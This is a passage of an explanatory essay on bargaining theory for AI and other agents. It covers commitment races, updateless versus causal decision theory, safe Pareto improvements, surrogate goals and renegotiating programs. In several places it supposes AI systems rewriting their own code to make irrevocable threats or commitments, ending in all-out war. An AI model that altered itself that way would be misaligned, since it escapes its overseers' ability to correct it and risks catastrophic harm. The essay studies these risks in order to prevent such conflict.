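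An updateless agent would still have an advantage if a proposer had predicted what it would do before it had a chance to commit. A causal agent could reduce that advantage by resolving early on to do whatever it would later wish it had committed to. One commenter objected that this resolution makes the agent a logical decision theorist. DiGiovanni disagrees, because a causal agent has a reason to keep such promises only where making them influences somebody. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin. He would have paid you $10,000 on heads if he had predicted that you would pay him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and you had no earlier chance to commit. An updateless agent would pay the $100, but a causal agent would refuse because committing now can't change the stranger's prediction.

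DiGiovanni also argues that earning more in such games does not show that evolution, markets or training will favour updateless agents. In the running example, a commitment to 50 helps only against proposers who can see it and adapt. Selection therefore favours responders whose firmness changes what proposers do, without favouring refusal in cases where firmness could have changed the offer but didn't.

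Some claims of superiority are also circular. If success means getting the most as judged before the facts are known, agents who maximize that succeed by definition. Training may also push agents away from this kind of maximizing. DiGiovanni cites Bell and colleagues (2021), who showed that under some assumptions, a common kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how much each action tends to pay, can settle only on policies that take both prizes in Newcomb's problem.

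These points count against a prediction about which agents will exist, but they leave open whether it is rational to refuse. DiGiovanni recognizes this. He is sympathetic to leaving the small prize in Newcomb's problem, and he says that people who find the updateless standard intuitive will naturally judge that causal agents lose.

### A constraint against being exploited

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how advanced AI systems might come into conflict, doubts that any simple decision theory will handle such situations well. He suggests giving an agent that maximizes its expected payoff a nearly absolute rule against letting others exploit it. A classifier checks whether each action the agent considers would amount to being exploited. If so, the agent either rules the action out or counts it as an enormous loss.

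If the responder counts accepting an unfair 40 as a loss of 1,000, it prefers war and refuses without any conflict between its policy and its act. Koons mentions a similar device for Gauthier's agents, who could approximate a constraint by attaching the greatest possible disutility to breaking it. This method turns a commitment into a preference, so it is open to Lewis's complaint that the new preference doesn't fit with the agent's other aims. An agent built with this preference from the start might have no older aims that conflict with it.

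The rule depends on the classifier, so an opponent could look for an exploitative deal that the classifier lets through. An opponent able to simulate the agent could try millions of variations. Kokotajlo proposes making the classifier treat any offer found by such a search as exploitation. The agent would then be vulnerable only to someone simulating it without its knowledge. He would also let the agent revise its idea of exploitation as it reflects, but have it apply the existing check to its own reasoning so that nobody could argue it out of the rule.

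Mistaking fair offers for unfair ones also hurts the responder. If the classifier made this mistake with one in ten fair offers of 50, the responder would fight a war worth 25 each time and lose an average of 2.5 per offer. The classifier would also have to judge whether the sincere offer of 40 is fair, which again raises the question of which standard of fairness to use.

An agent that cannot be exploited can still be harmed. An opponent already committed to attacking anyone who resists will attack it, and the agent will suffer even though the opponent gains nothing. Kokotajlo accepts that if enough opponents are like that, the constraint may do the agent more harm than good, unless the agent also values fairness for its own sake. One critic pointed out that the reasoning that leads one agent to adopt a rule against giving way could lead another to adopt a rule against being fair. The critic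 still expected such opponents to be rare, because an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose before it took that risk. Kokotajlo adds that agents have less reason to become bullies if they expect to meet many others with such defences.

### Which question each side is answering

Suppose a responder expects half of all proposers to adapt to its policy and the other half to offer 40 whatever it does. It has decided to insist on 50, though it has signed no contract, and any proposer can see that it has decided this. The offer is 40, so the proposer must be one of those who would offer 40 regardless.

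A causal decision theorist would have the responder accept, because accepting will now leave it best off. An updateless theorist would have it refuse, because the best policy before the offer was to insist on 50, which was worth 37.5 on average, against 32.5 for complying. Gauthier, in his later work, asks whether the responder is still better off for having made the commitment. It isn't, because a compliant responder would have had the same 40 without a war, so it should accept unless the commitment is part of a wider policy that has left it better off overall. DiGiovanni's argument about selection concerns which agents will become common, which depends on how many proposers adapt.

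The first two answers are both correct as calculations. The remaining dispute is whether a policy's value gives an agent any reason to follow it once the agent knows that this particular refusal will achieve nothing. Lewis and Parfit think it doesn't, and their cases are hard to answer when the refusal is ruinous. But a responder that agrees with them, and cannot bind itself in any other way, will struggle to convince a proposer that it would refuse an offer of 40.

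## When both sides are committed

Suppose the responder in the running example has irrevocably committed to refusing anything below 50. The proposer, who believes in equal gains, has irrevocably committed to offering 40. Neither knew of the other's commitment. The responder refuses the offer, and they fight a war worth 45 to the proposer and 25 to the responder, though both would have done better under either side's standard.

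A fairness commitment works by getting the other side to adapt. When both sides are committed, each has counted on the other to adapt.

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains how two sides can get into this position. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully because it threatens anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It is also a coward because it gives in to credible threats unless it fears for its reputation. When two of these agents meet, whichever binds itself first sets the terms, just as the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins in Chicken.

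A side moves first, in the sense that matters here, if it chooses its policy before learning about the other's. A proposer that works out the responder's policy and then picks an offer has moved second, even though it speaks first under the rules, and it will offer 50 to a responder that insists on 50. If it had settled on 40 before considering the responder, and the responder knew this, the responder would have had to adapt. Each side therefore gains by binding itself before it learns about the other.

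Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the danger and commit more carefully, because the race pushes them to commit before they have finished thinking. All of them would be better off if everyone learned more first, but each can gain by committing a little sooner. In his example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts a demand for more than Nash's solution as bullying, and the other a demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Although each only meant to protect itself, they end up in an all-out war when they meet many years later.

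People have fewer fights of this kind, partly because they are bad at making binding commitments. When a friend of Kokotajlo's was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things would have gone badly if she could have made the threat binding, as an AI system might by altering its own code. Kokotajlo was tentative about his claims when he published them, but a year later he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

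One of his readers suggested refusing to look as a defence. If a driver in a game of Chicken wears a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, both will keep their steering wheels, but each must guess whether the other will swerve.

### When a blind demand is worth the risk

A proposer who must choose an offer without knowing the responder's policy can play safe with 50, which a responder of either kind will accept. Or it can offer 40 and hope. If a share *h* of responders hold out for 50 and the rest accept 40, the lower offer is worth

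60(1 − *h*) + 45*h* = 60 − 15*h*

on average. This is more than 50 whenever *h* is below 2/3. A proposer who expects half of all responders to hold out gets an average of 52.5 by offering 40, so it accepts an even chance of war for an average gain of 2.5.

The responder faces a similar gamble. Insisting on 50 is better than settling for 40 only if more than 3/5 of proposers adapt, which means fewer than 2/5 have committed to offering 40. Both gambles become less attractive as war becomes more destructive.

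| Cost of war to each side | Offering 40 pays if the share of responders who hold out is below | Insisting on 50 pays if the share of proposers who won't adapt is below |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 45 | 2/9 | 2/11 |

Suppose war costs each side 15, half of responders hold out, and three in ten proposers won't adapt. Both sides know these figures, but neither knows which kind of opponent it will meet. A proposer who commits to offering 40 expects to get 52.5 instead of 50, and a responder who commits to holding out for 50 expects 42.5 instead of 40. Both commitments are reasonable bets, but if these two meet, they go to war. The proposer then gets 45, compared with 60 under its own standard and 50 under the responder's. The responder gets 25, compared with 50 under its own standard and 40 under the proposer's, so each would have done better to give way.

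In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that clever agents may still use strategies that risk war, even though both sides would always have preferred some deal to war. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of opponents will accept fair ones. But he thinks AI systems with values very unlike ours might still find aggressive demands worth the risk.

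### Why should the other side adapt?

A common piece of advice about commitment races is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that this wouldn't solve the problem even if all fair-minded agents agreed on what was fair. The policy deters a proposer that takes the responder's policy as given and responds as well as it can. But the responder has chosen not to treat the proposer's policy that way, because doing so would make it exploitable, and it has no good reason to be confident that the proposer will be more accommodating. The proposer may instead make a demand that nothing can change, expecting many responders to give in.

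In the running example, a proposer that wants only the largest share, and knows that the responder accepts probabilistically, will offer 50. But a proposer that fixed its offer in advance, because it expected most responders to give in, will still offer 40. The responder's choice of probability doesn't affect that offer, and war follows about two times in three.

The advice would work if nearly all capable agents followed it, perhaps because they had all reasoned to the same conclusion. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Agents may have to bargain over high stakes before they become very good at reasoning. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a negotiation differently or notice different evidence. The most effective way to bargain also depends on the other party, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

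Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, adds that the proposer can use the responder's own method against it, by checking the responder's standard of fairness and punishing the responder according to how far that standard is from the proposer's. Suppose the proposer believes 40 is fair, and the responder refuses anything below 50. The proposer could offer 50 with probability *p* and otherwise let war break out. War gives the responder 25, so it averages 50*p* + 25(1 − *p*), which is less than 40 if *p* is below 3/5. A responder choosing its best response would give up its standard and accept 40.

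Each side is now trying to teach the other a lesson, and the same reasoning supports both. Soto sees this as a trade-off that every bargainer faces. You can try to shape the other side's incentives, in case it will respond to you, or you can respond to the other side, in case it is trying to shape yours. The better choice depends on your prior beliefs about the other side.

Yudkowsky thinks such races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet an opponent that seems committed. He would accept a demand for $6 out of $10 only with some probability, so the other side would gain nothing by committing earlier. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to play so that nobody has a reason to outsmart them. If an opponent tried to win by being one step more sophisticated, he would treat it with contempt and refuse any offer from it below $9.

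Soto accepts that a very intelligent agent could behave like this but asks why most would. The principle that you shouldn't reward attempts to outsmart you is a view about fairness, and agents may not share it. Refusing also hurts the agent that refuses. An agent that expected most others to adapt to it would have good reason to be stubborn instead.

Yudkowsky's reply shows how an agent can avoid rewarding a race, but the other side might still run one. He has agreed that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have. Wei Dai, who devised an early version of updateless decision theory, is less confident that a solution exists even in principle. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought others had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in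 one game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn that into a general theory. Dai thought it just as plausible that agents would go on trying to win the race by being as clever as they could, or would mix racing with trade.

Kokotajlo agrees that there may be no simple rule, but he is cautiously optimistic about what will happen in practice. He expects few agents to start out as the pure bullies and cowards of his argument, because evolution or learning will usually have given them some defence against exploitation. Agents could also put off thinking about what their rivals might commit to until they understand bargaining better, and they could learn from history how well different ideas of fairness have worked, including between cultures that didn't share them.

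Kokotajlo also gave the example of kidnapping, which is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay to free someone they love. Dai was not reassured, because people often give in to threats, even empty ones, and AI systems that learn from people might be no better. Kokotajlo still ranked the problem among his highest priorities.

### Two agents that refuse to look

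An updateless agent can wait and learn whatever it likes instead of racing to commit, and then do what it would have wanted to commit to at the start. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some mistakes. If one of Kokotajlo's AI systems had chosen Nash's solution only because it had never considered the alternative, it could later ask what a wiser version of its past self would have chosen. But being updateless doesn't help if both systems know both solutions and each prefers its own, because each will refuse to let its demand depend on the other's.

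When both sides choose at the same time whether to commit, they are playing Chicken. Suppose each side in the running example either insists on its own standard or stays flexible, and that two flexible sides split the difference. In each pair of payoffs, the proposer's comes first.

| | Responder insists on 50 | Responder stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer insists on 60 | 45, 25 (war) | 60, 40 |
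| Proposer stays flexible | 50, 50 | 55, 45 |

Each side does best to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists. This gives two equilibria in which one side insists and the other is flexible. In a third, both choose at random, with the responder insisting half the time and the proposer a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in one encounter in eight, even though each side correctly judges how likely the other is to insist.

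Two updateless agents may not reach an equilibrium, because they may have started with different expectations. If the proposer initially thought that fewer than half of responders would insist, and the responder thought that fewer than a quarter of proposers would, both will insist and go to war. Either could have prevented the war by yielding on learning what the other was going to demand, but each has resolved not to act on that information.

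An agent also cannot easily decide which facts to act on. Soto points out that most knowledge is useful, but knowing how a rival is likely to behave can weaken an agent's position, and the agent cannot easily tell in advance what a line of thought will reveal. An agent that stops thinking early to protect its position may commit itself based on very poor guesses.

### Lee's argument that the race is easy to avoid

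Lee (2025), in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that agents don't have to commit before they have thought carefully. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) He had in mind AI systems so far apart that each learns about the other only by simulating it. Such a system can keep thinking as long as it commits before it runs the simulation and before its own reasoning grows too complicated for anyone else to simulate.

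Each side still has to guess what the other will demand, so Lee proposed a rule that limits the damage from a small mistake. Suppose two sides divide a pie and both commit to taking 51 per cent. Each considers the other entitled to 49 and destroys anything the other has above that. It also destroys half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51. Each loss leads to further destruction, but the added losses shrink at every step. Both sides end up with 47, so together they lose 6 points because their demands overlapped by 2.

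The second penalty discourages reckless demands. Without it, a side could demand 70 in the hope that its opponent would give in, and against a firm opponent it would still get 49, the same as if it had asked for less. With both penalties, a side that demands 70 from an opponent who wants 51 gets 28.

The rule keeps losses small only when the two demands are nearly compatible. If both sides commit to 55, each gets 35; if both commit to 60, each gets 20. Lee expected superintelligent agents to guess well enough to keep the overlap small.

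He soon became less sure of his argument. In a note dated 13 April 2025, he put its chance of working at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later he reported a flaw that might be fatal. The argument assumes that each side will refuse to yield to a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent that has made itself unable to negotiate. But a side could gain by adding an exception for any rock that committed itself before realizing the exception existed. Yielding to these rocks avoids a fight, and the exception can't have encouraged them to commit, because they didn't know about it.

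If everyone adds this exception, becoming a rock is a winning move for any agent that doesn't know it is one. Agents would again do better by committing in ignorance, which Lee had set out to prevent. He still thought his rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

One of Lee's readers instead expected fair outcomes because refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. An agent might try to hide that it had made this decision, but if most rocks were hiding one, everyone would suspect all rocks and refuse their offers. Lee thought this might be a better account than his own, although it requires refusals to influence agents who may be too simple to predict those refusals in any detail.

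### Models in which a side can back down

In many economic models of clashing demands, a side can give way after the clash has begun. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that a few bargainers are stubborn and always demand a fixed share, never accepting less. Everyone else can pretend to be stubborn, so bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give in. Neither side gets anything while they disagree, so "war" in this model amounts to delay.

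Suppose both sides demand 60 out of 100. Whoever gives in gets 40, and the other gets 60. If both discount the future at 1 per cent a day, a side that waits a day loses 0.4, which is 1 per cent of the 40 it could have had at once. It gains 20 if the other side gives in first, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 2 per cent chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate of 2 per cent a day.

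The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn. If one bargainer in a hundred is stubborn to begin with, the last pretenders give in after about 230 days. Two stubborn bargainers meet only once in 10,000 encounters, but the delay greatly reduces what everyone else gets. Because giving in immediately is as good as waiting, a pretender's position is worth only 40 on average. The two sides therefore lose at least 20 of the 100 they were dividing.

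The result is much better when one side asks for less. Suppose the proposer demands 60 and the responder 50. Giving in would bring the proposer 50 and the responder only 40, so the proposer loses more from a day's delay. It will wait only if the responder is giving in at a faster rate than the proposer is, so a responder that keeps holding out soon looks truly stubborn. By Abreu and Gul's formulas, a proposer only pretending to be stubborn gives in at the very start about 60 per cent of the time if one bargainer in a hundred on each side is truly stubborn, and about 75 per cent of the time if one in a thousand is.

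As stubborn bargainers become rarer still, the delay usually disappears. If they also make a wide enough variety of demands, the division comes to depend on patience, and equally patient sides get half each. But if the only stubborn demand on either side is 60, two equally patient sides still lose at least 20 between them to delay, however rare stubborn bargainers are.

This is encouraging for a responder who asks for an equal share, but the model is about agents who bluff. An agent that has actually bound itself counts as stubborn. If half the agents on each side had bound themselves, a quarter of encounters would pair two committed agents and never end in agreement. The results that assume stubbornness is rare therefore become less reassuring as binding commitments get easier to make.

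Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory by introducing stubborn demands into a laboratory bargaining game. Behaviour broadly matched the theory, including its prediction that participants would imitate the stubborn types, so people do seem to bluff about being committed when they can.

### Paying to concede

In Dutta's model, the two sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each side either sticks to its demand or backs down and accepts what the other has left for it. A side that backs down incurs a penalty, which in the simplest version is proportional to the amount it concedes. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round.

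The penalty for conceding protects a side that is getting very little. Suppose two sides expect to divide 100 into 90 and 10. Each values a payoff in the next round at nine-tenths of the same payoff now, and loses 1 for every unit it concedes. The weaker side now demands 13 instead of 10. Backing down would leave it with 10 − 3, or 7, while waiting a round for the usual division is worth 9, so it won't back down. The stronger side gets 87 − 3, or 84, by conceding and only 81 by waiting, so it concedes, and the 90–10 division can't last.

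Dutta applies this reasoning to bargainers who know each other well enough to avoid pointless delay. If they are equally patient and each pays a penalty of *k* per unit conceded, the ratio of one side's share to the other's must lie between

*k* / (1 + *k*) and (1 + *k*) / *k*

When *k* is 1, each side gets between a third and two-thirds. When *k* is 9, each gets between 47.4 and 52.6 per cent, and as *k* grows, the range narrows to an equal split. If one side's penalty for conceding is always twice the other's, that side ends up with two-thirds. As Schelling had argued, a side benefits from having more to lose by conceding.

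This is Kalai's proportional solution, which Dutta illustrates with two equally patient players who face equal penalties and divide 100 chips. If both can exchange each chip for $1, they take 50 each. If player 1 can instead exchange each chip for $3, player 1 takes 25 chips and player 2 takes 75, so each gets $75. Nash's solution would still give each of them 50 chips. Dutta's model therefore leads to a particular standard of fairness without assuming that anyone cares about fairness, but the standard depends on the penalties, which may be unequal.

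Real penalties include voters' anger and loss of face. From 1985 to 1988, Canada and the United States negotiated over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty, and its voters saw the dispute as a challenge to that claim, so its negotiators had little room to compromise. In a later round they avoided the sovereignty question, which in effect let them back down without an explicit concession.

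Dutta's mechanism needs later rounds. Dutta's bargainers can make new demands after an impasse, and strangers may start with extreme demands that soften over time. In the running example, a refusal leads straight to war. If neither side can then back down, the mechanism cannot work.

### One encounter or many

The contrast between a single encounter and a long relationship is even sharper in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025). Two players decide at the same time whether to commit to a demand, at a small cost, or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they divide the prize as they did before. If their commitments clash, they get nothing.

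When this game is played once, no player has a reason to commit to a fair share. Suppose the existing division is equal. Committing to half or less is pointless because staying flexible does at least as well and avoids the penalty for committing. Committing to 80 per cent is always worse than a gamble that commits to everything with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the gamble averages 90 per cent of the prize. An opponent that commits will demand more than half, so it clashes with either commitment, but the gambler incurs the penalty for committing less often. The same argument works against every demand short of the whole prize.

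Pei then lets the players meet repeatedly and makes each division the starting point for the next. A player who gives in once now risks getting little for a long time. If the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. They occasionally demand everything or stay flexible, and the small risk of facing a demand for everything makes committing to half worth the lost payoff. Fairness therefore depends on precedent, which two sides that meet only once don't have.

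In laboratory experiments, people are less greedy than theory predicts for a single encounter. When both players in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment could commit at the same time, theory predicted that the proposer would stay flexible and the responder would insist on 10 of the 12 euros. Instead, both usually committed to about half, and by the late rounds pairs were getting almost all the money available. Their commitments rarely clashed because most players had the same standard in mind. They also played repeatedly against new opponents, which let them learn what strangers would demand, and a mistake cost them only a few euros.

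## Avoiding war without agreeing on what is fair

A proposer committed to offering 40 and a responder committed to refusing anything below 50 cannot both get the split they want. But they could still agree in advance that a refusal will lead to a lottery for the whole prize, with a 0.6 chance of winning for the proposer and 0.4 for the responder. These are the odds they would have faced in a war, but they avoid the 15 lost to fighting.

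| After a refusal | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| War | 45 | 25 |
| Lottery | 60 | 40 |

Neither side has lowered its demand or accepted the other's standard. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds whatever the two sides would otherwise have done. Here, if the responder would have accepted the offer, the lottery never takes place, and if it would have refused, each side gains 15.

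The two sides have to agree on the lottery's odds, which may be impossible if one of them is hiding its strength. The loser also has to honour the result, even though a responder that loses the lottery has nothing and could still expect 25 from fighting. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes a version called simulated conflict, in which both sides abide by the outcome of a simulated war, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

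### Why demands must not rise

The lottery could make the responder exploitable, because a refusal now harms the proposer less. Suppose four responders in five hold out for 50 and the rest would accept 40. If refusal means war, offering 40 gives the proposer an average of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 45, or 48, so it does better by offering 50, which everyone accepts. If every responder has agreed to the lottery, offering 40 gives the proposer an average of 60 whether or not the responder accepts, so it offers 40. The responders who hold out then get 40 on average instead of 50.

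The responder is safe only if the proposer bargains as though refusal still meant war. If the proposer would have offered 40 anyway, the responder gets 40 instead of 25 by agreeing to the lottery. The lottery can't have encouraged an offer that the proposer would have made without it. It is therefore consistent with the purpose of Yudkowsky's rule, which is to give proposers no reason to make unfair offers, even though it may seem to break the rule because the responder does worse than under an equal split while the proposer does better.

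DiGiovanni considers two precise versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had declined to take part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would decline.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't. It might have chosen 60 because it expected most counterparts to take part, in which case failure would do little harm.

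In the running example, suppose only half of the responders who hold out have agreed to the lottery, and the proposer can't tell which. An offer of 40 is now worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 45, or 54, to the proposer, who therefore offers 40 to everyone. This satisfies participation independence, since all responders get the same offer. But two in five encounters now end in a real war. Without the lottery, the proposer would have offered 50 and there would have been no wars.

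DiGiovanni finds the case for participation independence simple, because a responder facing a proposer that satisfies it loses nothing by taking part. He is less sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary, though he notes that it would stop the arrangement from causing more conflict with those who stay out. The example suggests that this advantage is substantial, because participation independence protects a responder deciding whether to join, but not responders as a group, from the higher demands that the lottery encourages.

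### Delegates and surrogate goals

Oesterheld and Conitzer keep demands from rising by changing what the negotiators care about. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it considers wiser than itself. If both countries send armies to claim the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1.

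The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send a leader without an army and to treat a clash between the two leaders as worth −3, although it is actually harmless and worth 1 to each country. The commissions then have the same choices and act on the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Each parliament gives this instruction only if the other does too, because a country that sends only its leader loses 5 if the other sends an army.

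The argument assumes only that the commissions never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. It doesn't require predicting what the commissions will do.

A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats, and one side can adopt it alone. Suppose someone threatens to burn down a warehouse unless an AI negotiator pays. The owner could make the negotiator care just as much about an empty shed, so that it gives in equally often to threats against either building. If the shed is at least as easy to burn, the threatener loses nothing by threatening it instead. If the negotiator then refuses to pay, the owner loses only the shed. DiGiovanni suggests making the negotiator care slightly more about the new goal, which would give the threatener a reason to switch.

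*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a surrogate goal does not harm the threatener, unlike a commitment never to give in. It also doesn't require the owner to work out how strong each side's bargaining position is. But the threatener has to believe that the negotiator really cares about the shed.

The order of decisions may matter too. An owner who sets the demands before the negotiator cares about the shed may ask for too much, knowing that only a shed is at risk, whereas a negotiator that already cares about the shed has something to lose when it decides how much to demand.

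### Promises that others can check afterwards

Proving what a delegate cares about is hard, especially when the decision-makers are the ones with something at stake. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study promises that others can check afterwards from what happened.

The simplest approach is a promise not to do something. In one example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract. Alice is a lawyer and always gains by adding loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract that limits the damage, although a more complicated one would be better for both. If Alice publicly promises to add no loopholes, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. In this example, the promise raises both of their payoffs by exactly 1 for every combination of demands, so neither has a reason to change what they ask for. Anyone who reads the contract can see whether Alice kept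 her word.

In another example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. Each can claim it with a diplomatic announcement or with its navy. They agree to write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then do whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of choices.

| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
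| One writes "navy", the other "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The improvement in the first two rows comes from options that the countries would never have used by default. Each of these options gives one country control of the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. For example, if one country writes "navy", a random draw gives that country the whole seaway two times in three and gives it to the other country one time in three. The country that wrote "navy" then averages 5, and the other averages 2.

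If both countries write "navy", they toss a coin and fight a real war half the time. The agreement keeps this chance of war because replacing war with something harmless would give both countries more reason to write "navy". With the coin toss, every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the choices are as attractive relative to each other as before.

This method can't improve the running example. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no such agreement exists between two players if their default play could lead to two or more different pairs of payoffs that are efficient, meaning that neither side can gain without the other losing. Divisions of 60–40 and 50–50 both use up the whole prize, so they are efficient. If the two sides could credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they could replace war directly and leave the other outcomes unchanged, as the lottery does. But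 they would have to show that the lottery hadn't influenced those defaults.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes bringing in an outsider, which makes an improvement possible in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In the running example, the two sides could write down their demands and agree that, if the demands clash, they will each pay an investor 15 and hold the lottery instead of fighting. A clash would still leave them with 45 and 25, so they would have the same reasons as before to avoid one. If the investor expected a clash one time in eight, the right to collect 30 would be worth 3.75, and each side could receive almost 1.9 in advance, whether or not their demands clashed. The investor would have to trust the two sides not to take the money and then secretly coordinate their demands.

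### Rival lotteries

The proposer and the responder may also disagree about which improvement to use. A responder that believes in equal shares could insist on a fair coin toss, which would give each side an average of 50, while the proposer insists on a lottery weighted by each side's odds of winning the war. Both sides prefer either lottery to war, but if each accepts only its own lottery, they fight anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, where SPI stands for "safe Pareto improvement".

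*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. In the paper's example, two players are choosing a time to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get nothing.

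Each program contains an ordinary bargaining plan, such as always insisting on the player's favourite slot. If the other program isn't written to renegotiate, the program follows its plan. If it is, the two programs work out what outcome their plans would produce. When the plans clash, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. If any outcomes appear on both lists, the programs choose one, making sure that no other shared outcome is better for both players. Otherwise they follow their plans.

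The lists have to overlap without rewarding a player for being stubborn. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a benchmark called the Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff each player could get in any efficient outcome. The first two slots are efficient, so the minimum is 1 for each player. A player can then list the outcomes that give it at least its own minimum and give the other player exactly the larger of the other player's minimum and what the other player would have got anyway.

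Player 1 therefore lists slots 1 and 3, player 2 lists slots 2 and 3, and they meet in slot 3. Player 2 gets 1, the same as if it had accepted slot 1, so it gains nothing by holding out. Yudkowsky's descending concessions rest on a similar principle, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that he didn't prove that each side would choose to take part.

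A program may also list different outcomes for different opponents. If it offered everyone the same fallback, it might end up with that fallback when it could have had a better deal.

### What the minimum guarantees

When two sides can divide a prize in any way, the efficient outcomes include giving all of it to either side. The Pareto meet minimum is then zero for both, which is what a side would get by giving up the whole prize. The guarantee therefore helps a side only if war would be worse for it than that.

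| Cost of war to each side | War payoffs (proposer, responder) | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45, 25 | 45, 25 |
| 50 | 10, −10 | 10, 0 |
| 70 | −10, −30 | 0, 0 |

In the running example, where war costs 15, the guarantee adds nothing. If war cost each side 70, the guarantee would save the proposer 10 and the responder 30, for instance by leaving the prize unclaimed. If war cost each side 50, it would help only the responder. These gains are modest compared with those from the lottery, which would give the proposer 60 and the responder 40 however costly war was. But the guarantee doesn't require the two sides to agree on a lottery, and it would rule out the most ruinous wars.

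DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher minimum can be guaranteed under their assumptions, even if the programs renegotiate many times and each round must improve on the last outcome. Suppose each side believes that if it concedes very little, the other will eventually concede almost everything. Both then make only tiny concessions and finish barely above the minimum.

The result assumes that the sides commit independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first. Each side must be able to verify the other's program, including how it would have responded to a different program, and must know what every outcome is worth to the other. The result also assumes that neither side believes offering a fallback will make the other bargain harder against it, and that a side will offer a fallback if it expects to do equally well with or without one.

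The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary described the assumptions about beliefs as mild, but DiGiovanni's agenda is more cautious. It reports a flaw, pointed out by Lukas Finnveden, in how the programs offer fallbacks. Suppose player 2 would have agreed to slot 1 in the renegotiation because otherwise there would be no meeting. If player 1 offers slot 3 as a fallback regardless of how player 2 renegotiates, player 2 can refuse slot 1 and still get a payoff of 1. Player 1 then gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. The remedy is to withdraw the fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but says someone still has to confirm formally that it works.

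### Opting out and locking out

Even with that repair, a counterpart that refuses to take part might bargain harder against anyone who does. DiGiovanni replies that a counterpart has no reason to do this if it would lose the fallback as a result. That works if the counterpart looks closely at the terms on offer. But it may avoid doing so, for fear that the other side will exploit whatever the counterpart learns, and respond only to the fact that the other side uses such arrangements. It might take a responder's willingness to accept a lottery as a sign that the responder will do a lot to avoid war.

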